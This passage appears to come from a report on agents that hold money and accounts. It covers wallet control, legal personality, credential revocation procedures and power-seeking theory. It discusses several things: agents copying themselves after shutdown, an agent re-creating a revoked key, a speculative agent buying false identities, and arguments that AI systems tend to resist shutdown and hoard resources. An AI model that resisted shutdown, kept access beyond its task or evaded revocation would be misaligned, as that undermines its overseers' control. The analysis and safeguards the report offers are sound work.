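#### Who controls the earnings

If a self-funding agent copies itself, the developer can arrange the money in several ways. A developer who gives each copy its own wallet loses the income and can no longer stop the agent by cutting off its money. With a single shared wallet, the developer can take the profits and restrain the agents by withdrawing the funds. Qu and colleagues also describe a compromise in which each copy has a private wallet and sends part of any surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer. For example, a copy that kept $500 and sent on half of anything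 above that would send $100 from a balance of $700.

Qu and colleagues expect developers to choose the shared wallet or the compromise first, because both are profitable. In either case, a person would receive money from the agent, which makes it harder for that person to deny responsibility for it.

#### The "AI millionaire"

Truth Terminal is the best-known agent linked to a wallet, and people kept more control over it than its reputation suggests. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it from an open Llama model and gave it limited freedom to post on X, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. In October 2024, a cryptocurrency token inspired by its posts became valuable, and some people called it the first AI millionaire.

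Ettinger, in the Daily Dot, found a wallet worth nearly half a million dollars but questioned whether the agent, Truth Terminal, had become rich on its own. Traders of memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes, had donated the money. According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, the agent posted that it had no wallet and asked for help setting one up. A chatbot's posts are poor evidence about its finances, but Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, replied by asking if it wanted a wallet it controlled itself, which suggests he thought someone else held the key to the existing wallet.

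Ayrey controlled Truth Terminal's model and how freely it could post. X could suspend its account. Whoever held the private key could spend the money, and these sources don't show that the agent held the key. Qu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as managing its own wallet but still count it as only partly self-sovereign.

#### When even the developer has no key

Agents on Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, have their own wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and create successor agents, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026). The project runs on a network that uses secure enclaves. An agent can create and keep its private key inside an enclave, so that not even the person who launched the agent can copy the key.

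Hu and Fangting argue that nobody can stop an agent built this way. But they point out that the company behind a stablecoin can freeze an agent's coins and that websites can refuse to deal with it. An agent that couldn't spend its money might soon be unable to pay for computing.

### Should an AI system be able to hold property?

Hu and Fangting ask what happens to such an agent when its owner dies. The blockchain doesn't record the death, so the agent may keep trading. The heirs might legally own everything in the wallet but be unable to control it, because they have no key and nobody to send a court order to. Even if the agent runs out of money, anyone who tops up its wallet years later could start it again.

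Their paper, a work of speculative design, presents an imaginary technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If no heir does, verified people vote on a new owner, and if too few take part, the agent passes into common ownership. Hu and Fangting then look for ways to defeat their own rules. For example, a thief could bribe people to report a living owner as dead and then take over the agent. A waiting period in which the owner can object would help, but it would require more officials and identity checks.

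Another solution would be to let the agent own property itself. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) argues that agents can't be full economic participants while they lack a legal identity and can't hold assets or receive payments directly. Xu proposes a system based on blockchains, which let agents take part without anyone's permission and make very small payments to each other. But agents can already receive payments in a self-custody wallet; they just don't have legal title to the money. Giving them title would mainly allow a court to protect an agent's money from other people, possibly including its developer.

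Qu and colleagues argue, more practically, that if an agent causes harm and nobody can find its developer, the victim needs someone to sue. The law could give the agent a limited legal personality, similar to a company's, without giving it human rights. Courts could then fine the agent or order it to stop, and the law could also require it to carry insurance or put down a deposit.

Developers could use the agent to escape liability. Suppose an agent with $500 causes $50,000 of damage. If only the agent were liable, the victim would lose at least $49,500, while the developer would keep any profits already paid out. Qu and colleagues therefore suggest letting authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds while still holding liable anyone who helped deploy it or benefited from it, especially those who left out required safeguards. That seems sensible, but if those people can be found, the victim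 has less need to sue the agent.

#### Holding property through a company

A company can already own a domain, sign a contract and owe money. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act includes corporations and limited liability companies in its definition of a "person". A developer could have a company own the accounts and wallet while an agent runs the business. The company would usually have a registered address and people who can answer for it, and it could open a bank account after the usual checks. This arrangement offers most of the practical benefits of giving the agent legal personality without creating a new kind of legal person.

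Limited liability remains a problem, because a company with $500 can't pay a $50,000 claim any more than an agent can, so insurance matters here too. The people named as the company's owners may also have little to do with it. In the final stage of Hu and Fangting's scenario, an agent sets up an empty online organisation, buys false identity credentials and hires people to pass biometric checks for it. On paper the organisation has a verified human owner, but nobody can arrange to meet them. No one has documented an agent doing all this, but the scenario shows why a name in a register isn't enough.

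For now, holding property through a company with an active human director seems better than letting an agent own it directly. The director should be able to stop the agent and withdraw its money, because someone who is responsible for an agent but has no control over it can do little to prevent harm.

### The privacy of the people behind agents

Making ownership easier to trace threatens the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, warns that services could link the activities of several agents to each other and to the person they work for. An agent's instructions can reveal more than a browsing history does. Visits to airline websites suggest that someone is planning a trip, but a request to an agent might also reveal a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the traveller's employer doesn't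 know about.

Flanagan points out that a service can check whether an agent has permission to do something without knowing who gave it. A hotel, for example, needs to know that the agent may book a room and that someone will pay, but it may not need to know which other agents the guest uses.

How much a service needs to know about its customer depends on what could go wrong. If an agent pays a fraction of a cent in advance for one database request, the seller is owed nothing and has little reason to ask for a name. A hosting company that bills at the end of the month needs someone to collect from, although a payment company could know the customer's identity on its behalf. Where an agent could cause serious harm, there is a stronger case for making sure someone can identify the person responsible.

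Still, not every service needs the person's name. An employer can record an agent's sponsor in its own directory and disclose the name when there is a legal reason to. Services can also identify the same agent in different ways, so that they can't easily compare records. Ganesan's proposed authenticator would help, because it uses a different key for each service. The version of auth.md in which the agent's provider vouches for the user is less private, because each service receives the user's verified email address or phone number and could use it to match its records with those of other services.

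If one trusted organisation holds the responsible person's name, it may learn about everything the agent does, and a leak could expose all of it at once. The organisation should therefore store the link between the agent and that person separately from records of the agent's activities, and delete those records once nobody needs them.

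## Ending access when the task is over

Stopping an agent doesn't cancel anything it acquired. If Maya shuts down the agent that built her website, Cloudflare still accepts the agent's key and bills her every month, because it can't tell that the task is over. Someone has to end each kind of access with the company that provides it, and doing this in the wrong order can leave the agent able to regain access.

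### The closing-down procedure

The person responsible for the agent, such as its sponsor, should start by listing what the agent acquired, using its logs, the project folder, the inbox and the card statement. Eight steps follow.

1. Stop new actions by shutting down the agent, any agents it passed work to and any jobs it scheduled.
2. Cancel its permission to create or renew credentials.
3. Revoke the remaining tokens and keys, including keys the agent created itself.
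4. Cancel subscriptions with the sellers, then withdraw the agent's permission to charge a card or bank account.
5. Move unspent money back to its owner.
6. Transfer the accounts that someone still needs and close the others, after saving their data and logs.
7. Store a record of what the agent acquired, who approved it and how each item ended.
8. Try the old credentials to confirm that they fail, then delete every copy.

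Even the first step, shutting the agent down, can go wrong. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a worst case in which an organisation believes it has shut down an agent that has copied itself, but the copies keep running. The organisation may still have to answer for what they do. The report suggests limiting in advance how much an agent can spend and how many copies can run.

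The record in step 7 should let someone work out later what the agent did and with whose permission. It should list each key by name and never include the key itself, because logs can leak too.

A good test in step 8 uses a harmless request, such as listing the account's domains. The tester sends it once with the old key and once with a key that should work. If both fail, the service may be down. The tester should also try to renew any old token. If that succeeds, the service has issued a new token, which someone must also revoke.

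### Why the order matters

Suppose Maya's agent also checks her site every hour, and it holds both an ordinary key and a token that can create keys. At 2:00 she revokes the key but leaves the agent running. At 2:01 the agent's request fails, so it uses the token to create another key and continues. At 2:05 she revokes the token, but the new key still works and she doesn't know it exists. The agent needn't be malicious to do this, since replacing a broken key is a reasonable way to finish a job. Maya could have prevented the second key by stopping the agent and revoking the token before she revoked the original key.

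Revoking only the agent's access token also fails to end access under the auth.md protocol, because the identity assertion stays valid and the agent can exchange it for another token. Cancelling the assertion may not be enough either, because WorkOS's *For agent providers* tells the agent to register again when its assertion stops working. If the agent's provider is still willing to vouch for the user, the service may let the agent back in. The user therefore needs to withdraw consent with the provider too.

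If Maya closed an account before withdrawing its balance, she might be unable to sign in to get the money, and she might still owe the next payment if she removed her card before cancelling a subscription. An inbox that the agent used for sign-ups should be among the last accounts to close, because services may send password resets and closing confirmations there. Before closing it, it's safest to change the contact address on every account being kept.

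Some cases call for a different order. No company can cancel the key to a self-custody wallet, so the owner should move the money as soon as the agent stops and keep the key file until the transfer has gone through. If a thief may have a key, the owner should revoke it immediately and then start again from step 1. If the live website uses a key to reach its database, revoking that key will break the site, so Maya should create and install a replacement first unless the key has leaked.

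### How revocation reaches a service

A person can often revoke a key on the service's settings page. That works for one account but is slow for a company with hundreds of agents, so standards bodies have defined messages that software can send instead.

#### Token revocation requests

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the basic request for cancelling a token. An application sends the token back to the server that issued it, along with proof of the application's identity. The server checks that the token belongs to that application and then cancels the token.

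Servers that follow the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends that they be able to cancel access tokens. When a server cancels a refresh token, it should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same grant if it can. Cancelling an access token may leave the refresh token working, so an application that can send only one request should send the refresh token.

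The server reports success both when it has cancelled the token and when the token it received was invalid. If a script cuts off the last character of a token when copying it, the server won't recognise the shortened token and will report success, while the real one still works. This is a good reason to test old credentials instead of relying on the server's reply.

The request also cancels only one token at a time. Chen and Su (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, point out that cancelling an agent's token this way can leave the agents it delegated work to with valid tokens. They propose a request that specifies an agent and how many levels of delegation to cancel. In their example, one request cancels the agent, three agents below it and 15 tokens, and the reply lists any failures. The proposed request can also suspend an agent for a fixed time or remove only some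 of its permissions.

That would make steps 2 and 3 much easier, but it's only a proposal by two engineers at China Mobile. Its security section is still blank, and the draft was due to expire on 29 October 2026. IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), another draft, would let one authenticated request cancel all of a user's tokens at a server. That suits an employee who is leaving, but someone who wanted to stop one agent would also cut off the others that use that server.

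#### Back-channel logout

OpenID Connect is a standard built on OAuth that lets people sign in to one site with an account from another. *OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout 1.0 incorporating errata set 1* (Jones and Bradley, 2023) describes how the sign-in provider can tell other sites that a user has signed out. The companies' servers contact each other directly, through a "back channel", so this method works even if the user has closed the browser.

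The provider keeps a list of the sites where the user is signed in. When the user signs out, the provider sends each site a logout token, a signed message that names the user, the session or both. The site checks the signature and ends the matching sessions. The provider has to be able to reach the site, so a site behind a company firewall may never receive the message.

Logging out does little to stop an agent that works in the background. Such an agent often has "offline access", which lets an application keep working while the user is away. Jones and Bradley say that a site normally shouldn't revoke refresh tokens with this permission when the user signs out. That makes sense for a calendar app, which people expect to keep updating overnight, but it means an employee can sign out of everything and leave an agent's access intact. Software can also separate logout from token revocation more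 than a customer expects. Authlete, which sells software for running sign-in servers, warns that its function for creating logout tokens doesn't revoke any other tokens.

#### The revocation message in auth.md

The auth.md protocol has a broader message for when the agent's provider vouched for the user. Suppose Maya's agent registered with a survey service this way, and she no longer wants the agent to have access.

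1. Maya opens the settings in her agent provider's product and disconnects the survey service. This works only if the provider has kept a list of the services it vouched to.
2. The provider sends the service a Security Event Token, which is a signed message about a security event. It names the provider, the user and the service, and states that the provider has revoked the identity assertion.
3. The service checks the message in much the same way as it checked the provider's original statement about Maya.
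4. The service finds every credential it issued for Maya through that provider and cancels them all.
5. The service replies that it has accepted the message, or reports an error.

WorkOS says that when it launched the protocol in May 2026, the provider sent a logout token instead. The current message fits better because it ends the agent's registration and everything that depends on it. WorkOS keeps a separate address for cancelling a single access token.

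The message identifies the user but not the agent, so if Maya had two agents from the same provider using the survey service, both would lose access. The message also doesn't help if she confirmed the registration herself with a code or if the agent registered anonymously, because then no provider vouched for her. In those cases the service has to offer its own way to cut the agent off. WorkOS advises services to give their operators a way to revoke all of a customer's agent credentials at once in an emergency.

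#### Shared security signals

Companies may want to tell each other about security events besides logouts. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three final standards for sharing security events as they happen. One defines how systems deliver messages, and another, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines messages about changes to a session.

The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2025) gives an example in which a company tells a service that it has revoked a session because the user's device no longer meets the company's rules. The message identifies the user, the device and the organisation. A company could send a similar message when it suspends an agent, if the service could tell which sessions belonged to that agent.

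Products from different companies also have to use the standards the same way. A profile meant to ensure this went out for public review in July 2026, but reviewers found problems. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided in September to revise the profile and repeat its 15-day and 60-day reviews.

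These messages reach only services that someone has already connected. If an agent created an account through an ordinary sign-up form, the account isn't on the provider's list, so the service won't receive a message.

### The delay after revocation

Revocation can take effect late even when the message arrives. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that the delay depends on how the service checks access tokens. Some tokens are only references, which the service checks with the issuer at each request. The issuer can then refuse a revoked token almost immediately, although the revocation may take a moment to reach all of the issuer's servers.

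Other tokens are self-contained. They include the permissions, the expiry time and the issuer's signature, so the service can check them without contacting anyone. The signature on a revoked token is still genuine and the expiry time hasn't changed, so the service keeps accepting it until it expires:

delay = token's lifetime − token's age when someone revokes it

If the issuer creates a one-hour token at 2:00 and Maya revokes it at 2:10, the service accepts it for another 50 minutes. An agent sending one request a second could send 3,000 more in that time. The table assumes that revocation is equally likely at any point in the token's life.

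| Token's lifetime | Longest delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours |

Checking with the issuer on every request that a token is still valid removes most of the delay before a revocation takes effect, but it slows each request and stops the agent whenever the issuer is down. A service could instead check routine requests itself and contact the issuer only before serious actions, such as payments or deletions. It could also check each request against a stored list of recently revoked tokens, although the issuer would need a way to send it updates.

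The delay affects the test in step 8. If an old token still works just after revocation, the revocation may have failed or the service may be checking only the signature and expiry time. The tester can find out which by trying the token again after it should have expired. Until then, shutting down the agent is the main protection, which is another reason to do that first, although it doesn't help if someone else has a copy of the token.

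### Revocation without a central issuer

An agent on the open internet may deal with services that its principal has never heard of. It can identify itself to them with a credential that anyone can verify, signed by an organisation the services trust. The issuer doesn't need to know who checks the credential, which is good for privacy, but this also means it doesn't know whom to tell when it cancels one. Reid and colleagues conclude that a cancellation can't be broadcast reliably without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check the credential. An issuer can publish a list of cancelled credentials, but this protects only the services that look at it.

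The usual substitute is to make credentials expire quickly, so that an issuer can end an agent's access by not issuing the next one. This works well for a ten-minute task, but Reid and colleagues point out that it suits long-running agents badly because the issuer has to keep replacing their credentials. An agent that runs for 30 days on one-hour credentials needs 720 of them, and any failed renewal could interrupt its work.

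Reid and colleagues compare the situation with secure websites before Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues the certificates browsers use to check a site's identity. This automation made certificates almost universal. No equivalent exists for agents, and Reid and colleagues doubt that any single party has the authority or funding to build one, though they suggest that a standards body might do it with government money.

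A national registry could be another starting point. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that the Cyberspace Administration of China has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, capabilities and compliance certificates. But foreign services might not consult it, and it would not necessarily let anyone cancel an agent's credentials.

### Retiring an agent without deleting its record

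After revoking an agent's credentials, it may be tempting to delete the agent's entry from the company's records as well. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping it, and they give each agent identity one of four states. They name the states without defining them at length, but in practice they would work roughly like this:

| State | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | Nothing yet; the company has recorded its owner and permissions | A new invoice agent is waiting for approval |
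| Active | Use its credentials within its permissions | The agent is paying invoices |
| Suspended | Nothing until someone restores its access | The agent paid an unfamiliar supplier, and the head of finance is investigating |
| Retired | Nothing ever again; its record remains | The charity has switched to another system |

Suppose the charity retires its invoice agent in March, and in June an auditor asks about a $4,000 payment. The bank's records include the identifier of the agent that made it. The auditor can use that identifier to look up who was responsible for the agent, what it had permission to do and which tools it used, but only if the charity kept the agent's entry. The entry also makes it harder for anyone to deny having approved the agent.

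Suspension is useful when nobody yet knows whether something is wrong. Surapani and colleagues list many reasons to revoke an agent's access, including a leaked credential, unusual activity, a change of model and the end of the task. Unusual activity may turn out to be harmless, so suspending the agent makes more sense than retiring it. When the task is over, the company can retire the agent straight away.

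Marking an agent as retired in the company's directory doesn't disable its keys at outside services, so the company should do this only after finishing the closing-down procedure. The retired agent's record should contain no working secrets, and the company shouldn't keep personal information in it forever.

### When the agent outlives the session

Some agents are supposed to keep working after the user who authorised them has signed out. In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities, Bengio and colleagues say organisations need a clear policy on whether such an agent's credentials then expire, transfer to someone else or need fresh authorisation. They don't recommend one of the three.

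Suppose Maya's agent checks a funder's website every Monday and uses her work mailbox to email upcoming deadlines to her colleagues at the charity. She leaves on 1 June, and the next deadline is 20 June.

If the credentials expire when she leaves, nobody can use the agent to get into her mailbox. But the emails stop too, and the charity may miss the deadline if nobody notices.

If the charity transfers the credentials to Maya's colleague Tom, the emails continue without a break. But the agent can still read Maya's old messages, and the mail system may keep recording its actions under her name. Tom also becomes responsible for permissions he didn't choose.

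If the charity requires fresh authorisation, the agent pauses until Tom approves. He can connect the agent to a shared mailbox and let it send messages but not read them. If he is on holiday until 21 June, the charity misses the deadline, as it might have if the agent's access had expired.

Fresh authorisation is the best choice here, provided the charity asks Tom in May. For a task that was meant to finish, expiry is simpler and safer. Transfer makes more sense for things the organisation owns, such as a domain or a hosting account, than for credentials that represent a particular person. Bengio and colleagues say that an agent shouldn't be able to transfer its own credentials, so a person should make any transfer.

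A long-running agent can change even if the person responsible stays the same, because its developer may replace the model or someone may give it new tools. Bengio and colleagues say that whoever deploys the agent should verify its identity again when the model changes. Surapani and colleagues recommend asking for approval again when an agent gains a tool, since an agent with permission to read a calendar might later be able to make payments.

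### Closing down the website example

Maya's agent has finished her website. She wants the site to stay online but doesn't want the agent to be able to change it or spend more money. The table shows what she should cancel, what she should keep and what she can only let run out.

| Item | What happens to it | What Maya should do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's hosting key | Cancel | Revoke it at Cloudflare, test it, then delete the copies in the project folder and Stripe's password store |
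| Other keys the agent created | Cancel | Replace any that the site needs, then revoke the old ones |
| The agent's use of Maya's Stripe login | Cancel | Sign out of Stripe's tool on the agent's machine |
| Stripe's permission to use the Cloudflare account | Cancel | Add a card at Cloudflare first, check that it will pay the bills, then remove the connection |
| Hosting account | Keep | Check that she can sign in without Stripe or the agent |
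| Subscription | Keep if the site needs it | Otherwise cancel it with Cloudflare |
| Domain | Keep | Turn on automatic renewal and confirm the contact email address |
| The first year of the domain | Can only run out | Nothing, since deleting the domain early brings no refund |

If Maya uses Stripe's tool to remove the hosting service from the project, the service itself shuts down, so she might take her site offline when she meant only to remove the agent's access. She should instead revoke the key at Cloudflare, then check that the old key fails and the website still loads.

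If she prefers to keep paying through Stripe, she could lower the $100 monthly limit to a little above the price of the subscription. But if Stripe also pays for the domain, the limit has to cover the yearly renewal as well. Otherwise the renewal payment could fail months later and she could lose the domain.

If Maya later wants to take the site down, she should save its contents, cancel the subscription, turn off the domain's renewal and close the hosting account once she no longer needs it. The domain will lapse at the end of its year, and a stranger could eventually register it and receive email sent to its addresses, including password resets. If Maya used one of those addresses for other accounts, she should update those accounts well before the domain lapses.

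### How many accounts nobody looks after

An orphaned account still works but has no person responsible for it. Such accounts are hard to count because a survey of security managers would miss the many that their organisations don't know about. Surapani and colleagues describe "shadow agents", which use tools without anyone having registered them with the organisation.

Security researchers cited by Reid and colleagues could link the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. This doesn't show how many accounts are orphaned, since one person could be looking after all 88, but it suggests that checking each account by hand would be impractical for many owners.

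Services could produce a better count than surveys can. If they labelled accounts that agents created, as WorkOS suggests, they could report how many had gone 90 days without a person signing in. Some of those accounts would still be in use, because an agent may run a website on its own, so the service could email the owners and count only the accounts whose owners didn't reply.

A single company can learn a lot by comparing its list of agents with its card statements and the welcome emails in its inboxes. Surapani and colleagues warn against responding to the findings with burdensome rules, because these encourage employees to set up agents in secret. Registering an agent should be easier than working around the system.

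### What NIST and the IETF are working on

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out how to identify agents. Bengio and colleagues report that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026. They also cite a paper from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which says that organisations can't realise the benefits of agents without understanding how to identify and authorise them. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post on NIST's blog, argues for a strong identity foundation.

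The IETF's basic standard for revoking tokens dates from 2013, and the proposals to extend it to whole agents or users are only drafts. Flanagan reports that agent identity was a recurring theme at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco. Groups working on OAuth and on identities for running programs held a joint session, and another session dealt with tracing what agents do on people's behalf.

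The joint session discussed whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. This matters for revocation. If 1,000 customers use the same agent software and a service knows only the software's name, it can't block one misbehaving copy without blocking all 1,000. If each copy has its own identifier, the service can block just that one, but it must keep track of 1,000 identifiers and any agents those copies create.

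## When gathering or keeping resources counts as power-seeking

Power-seeking means gaining or keeping general-purpose means of influence, such as money or access, because they help with many different goals. According to a long-running argument, capable AI systems will tend to do this whatever their developers built them for. If so, a hosting account that an agent left behind after a task could be a small example, though finding the account doesn't explain why it is still open. The argument applies much better to some agents than to others, depending largely on whether anything after the task matters to the agent.

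### Why resources help with most goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more energy and computing hardware, and no built-in reason to care who loses them.

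The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some instrumental goals, including survival, better technology and more resources, would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" and compares pursuing these goals to filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has an urge to file one, but people with very different aims do it because not filing would get in the way of those aims.

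Some critics reply that this projects human ambition onto machines, which don't share our evolutionary history. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) answers that the argument relies on power being useful, not on machines resembling humans. The paper takes another version of the objection more seriously, which is that developers, unlike evolution, can try to produce systems that don't seek power, and that this may not be very hard.

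Bostrom's argument for survival also assumes that the agent's goal extends into the future, and his argument for gathering resources assumes that they are worth the effort. The second condition is now easy to meet, since an agent can open an account with one command. The first is much less certain for an agent started to build one website.

### A mathematical definition of power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states the argument mathematically. Its model has situations, called states, and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a score. The discount rate γ, usually between 0 and 1, determines how much future scores count. A score k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, so an agent with γ near 1 is far-sighted and an agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead. An optimal policy is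 a way of acting that achieves the highest possible total of these discounted scores.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they take a probability distribution over possible goals and work out the best total the agent could achieve from that state under each goal. They subtract the score of the state the agent is already in, since it can't change that, and then take the average:

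power of a state = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over goals of (best achievable total − score of the current state)

The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with many goals, while someone who is physically restrained has little power.

Turner and colleagues say an action "seeks power" if it leads to states with more power than the alternative would. The definition doesn't mention motives, so an agent that crashes before it can close an account has "sought" more power than one that closed it, as long as the open account lets the agent do more. In everyday use, "power-seeking" implies that the agent acted to gain or keep power, so a theorem about the technical sense doesn't show whether an agent is power-seeking in the everyday sense.

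The main result is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose one action leads to a set of options, and another leads to a matching set plus extra ones. A goal gives each state a score, and those scores can be rearranged among the states. Under certain conditions, for any goal, at least as many of the possible rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other.

### An account with four uses

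Suppose an agent has to decide whether to close an account and can't undo the decision. Closing it leads to one outcome, and keeping it lets the agent choose among four others. If the value of each outcome to the agent is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the five is equally likely to be the best. The best outcome therefore requires keeping the account 80% of the time.

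Counting rearrangements gives the same answer. There are 120 ways to assign five different values to five outcomes. The outcome in which the account is closed has the highest value in 24 of them, and an outcome that requires the account has it in the other 96.

The case also shows how the power formula works. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, closing the account leaves the agent with a power of 0.5, the average value of a single outcome. Keeping it gives 0.8, the average value of the best of four. These averages depend on the even spread, but the 80% chance holds for any continuous distribution.

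If the agent looks only one step ahead (γ = 0), the four later outcomes don't affect its decision. Turner and colleagues point out that in this case, if scores are identically distributed, an action that leads to more options is no more likely to be optimal than one that leads to fewer. If closing the account and keeping it each lead to one next state, the 80% chance that keeping it is optimal falls to 50%.

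Whether the agent can undo the decision also matters. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the power of those states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible scores. With scores from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, that is at most 0.01. So an agent gives up very little power by closing an empty free account that it could reopen with one command, but much more by deleting the only copy of a database or of a wallet's private key. If the theory is right, agents have the most reason to keep what they couldn't get back, and making an account easy to replace gives them less reason to hoard it.

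### The step from useful to pursued

Bostrom infers that agents will probably pursue resources because resources would be useful to them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that being a billionaire would help with many of Gallow's own aims, but Gallow is still unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Thorstad (2026) similarly argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most people could use the money from robbing a bank, but they also care about other people and the law.

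Gallow then asks what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do if it were perfectly rational. In a one-off choice between two actions, neither is more likely than the other. In a series of choices, such an agent is more likely to keep its options open. In Gallow's example, a different prize is on offer each day, and taking one ends the game. With five prizes and no penalty for waiting, an agent that plans ahead takes the first prize only if it wants that one most, so it waits 80% of the time, by the same calculation as for the account.

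But Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or staying alive. An agent that prefers having more choices later might play Russian roulette if surviving each round gives it another choice and the safe option ends the game. Gallow also warns that an action can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely.

For accounts, Gallow and Turner disagree less than this suggests. People and agents mostly value an account for what they can do with it later, and Gallow does find a bias in decisions of that kind. Whether the bias leads an agent to keep a particular account depends on what the account costs, what it allows and what the agent is trying to do.

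#### What counts as one outcome

Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. Suppose designers replace the single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good way to predict what the agent would do.

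The account example has the same weakness. Suppose there are four ways to close the account, each with a differently worded confirmation email. If each counts as a separate outcome, there are four outcomes without the account and four with it, and the 80% drops to 50%. A real agent almost certainly wouldn't care about the wording, but deciding which differences it cares about requires knowing something about its goals, and the calculation was supposed to work without that knowledge.

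#### Goals that somebody chose

Developers don't pick an agent's goals at random. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorems ignore this, a problem he calls designer neutrality. They show what could happen if nobody used judgement in designing the agent, but the useful question is what will happen given the choices designers actually make. Most rearrangements of an agent's values would make it avoid shutdown, but this doesn't mean it could easily have ended up with those values. Thorstad compares this to a person who helps an old lady across the street. The person's helpfulness is hardly a matter of luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

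In the worked case, the developer could weaken the agent's reason to keep the account by adding a bonus to the value of closing it. If the five values are still spread evenly between 0 and 1 before the bonus, adding 0.3 lowers the chance that the best outcome needs the account from 80% to about 50%, and adding 0.5 lowers it to about 31%. These figures assume that the agent learns the preference the developer intended, which is the difficult part.

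#### What the original authors left open

Turner and colleagues were more cautious in the 2019 paper than some who later used it. They prove results about optimal policies in a simplified world and acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Turner had also softened an earlier version of the theory in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, because one supposed link between power and instrumental convergence was "a bit tautological". In 2022 Turner raised the more basic doubt that an agent trained with rewards may not learn to pursue reward at all, and later researchers took it up.

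### What happens when agents are trained

Turner and Tadepalli later addressed the first of these limits in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which shows that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to tend to seek power. Its way of making decisions only has to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Many imperfect ways of making decisions have this property. If more outcomes require the account than don't, more of the possible goals will lead such an agent to keep it than to give it up.

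This still leaves the objection that training shapes an agent's goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that fit how the agent behaved during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level fitted its behaviour equally well as goals. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

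Suppose a trained agent meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or carry on. We can't tell from training how the agent values states it never visited. If a goal fits the training and favours shutting down, we can swap the value of shutdown with the value of another new state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. This gives a goal that fits the training just as well but favours carrying on. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training. With four such states, that is at least 80%.

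Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions the proof needs. The agent has to learn a goal, chosen at random from those that fit its training. Rewards can't be negative, and the agent has to be far-sighted. No state from training can be reachable from the new situation. The last assumption seems doubtful for an agent that opens hosting accounts, because its work probably resembles its training in many ways. The result is more worrying for things that training never covered. For instance, if a developer deletes the test environment after every training task, the agent's training may provide no evidence about whether it would close a real account.

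*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is instrumentally convergent, but also limits on how well the claim predicts behaviour. According to the paper, it is likely to be more predictive for agents that have a chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. It is therefore probably least useful for predicting what happens to minor resources, such as a forgotten hosting account with a $100 monthly limit.

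### Agents whose goals end with the task

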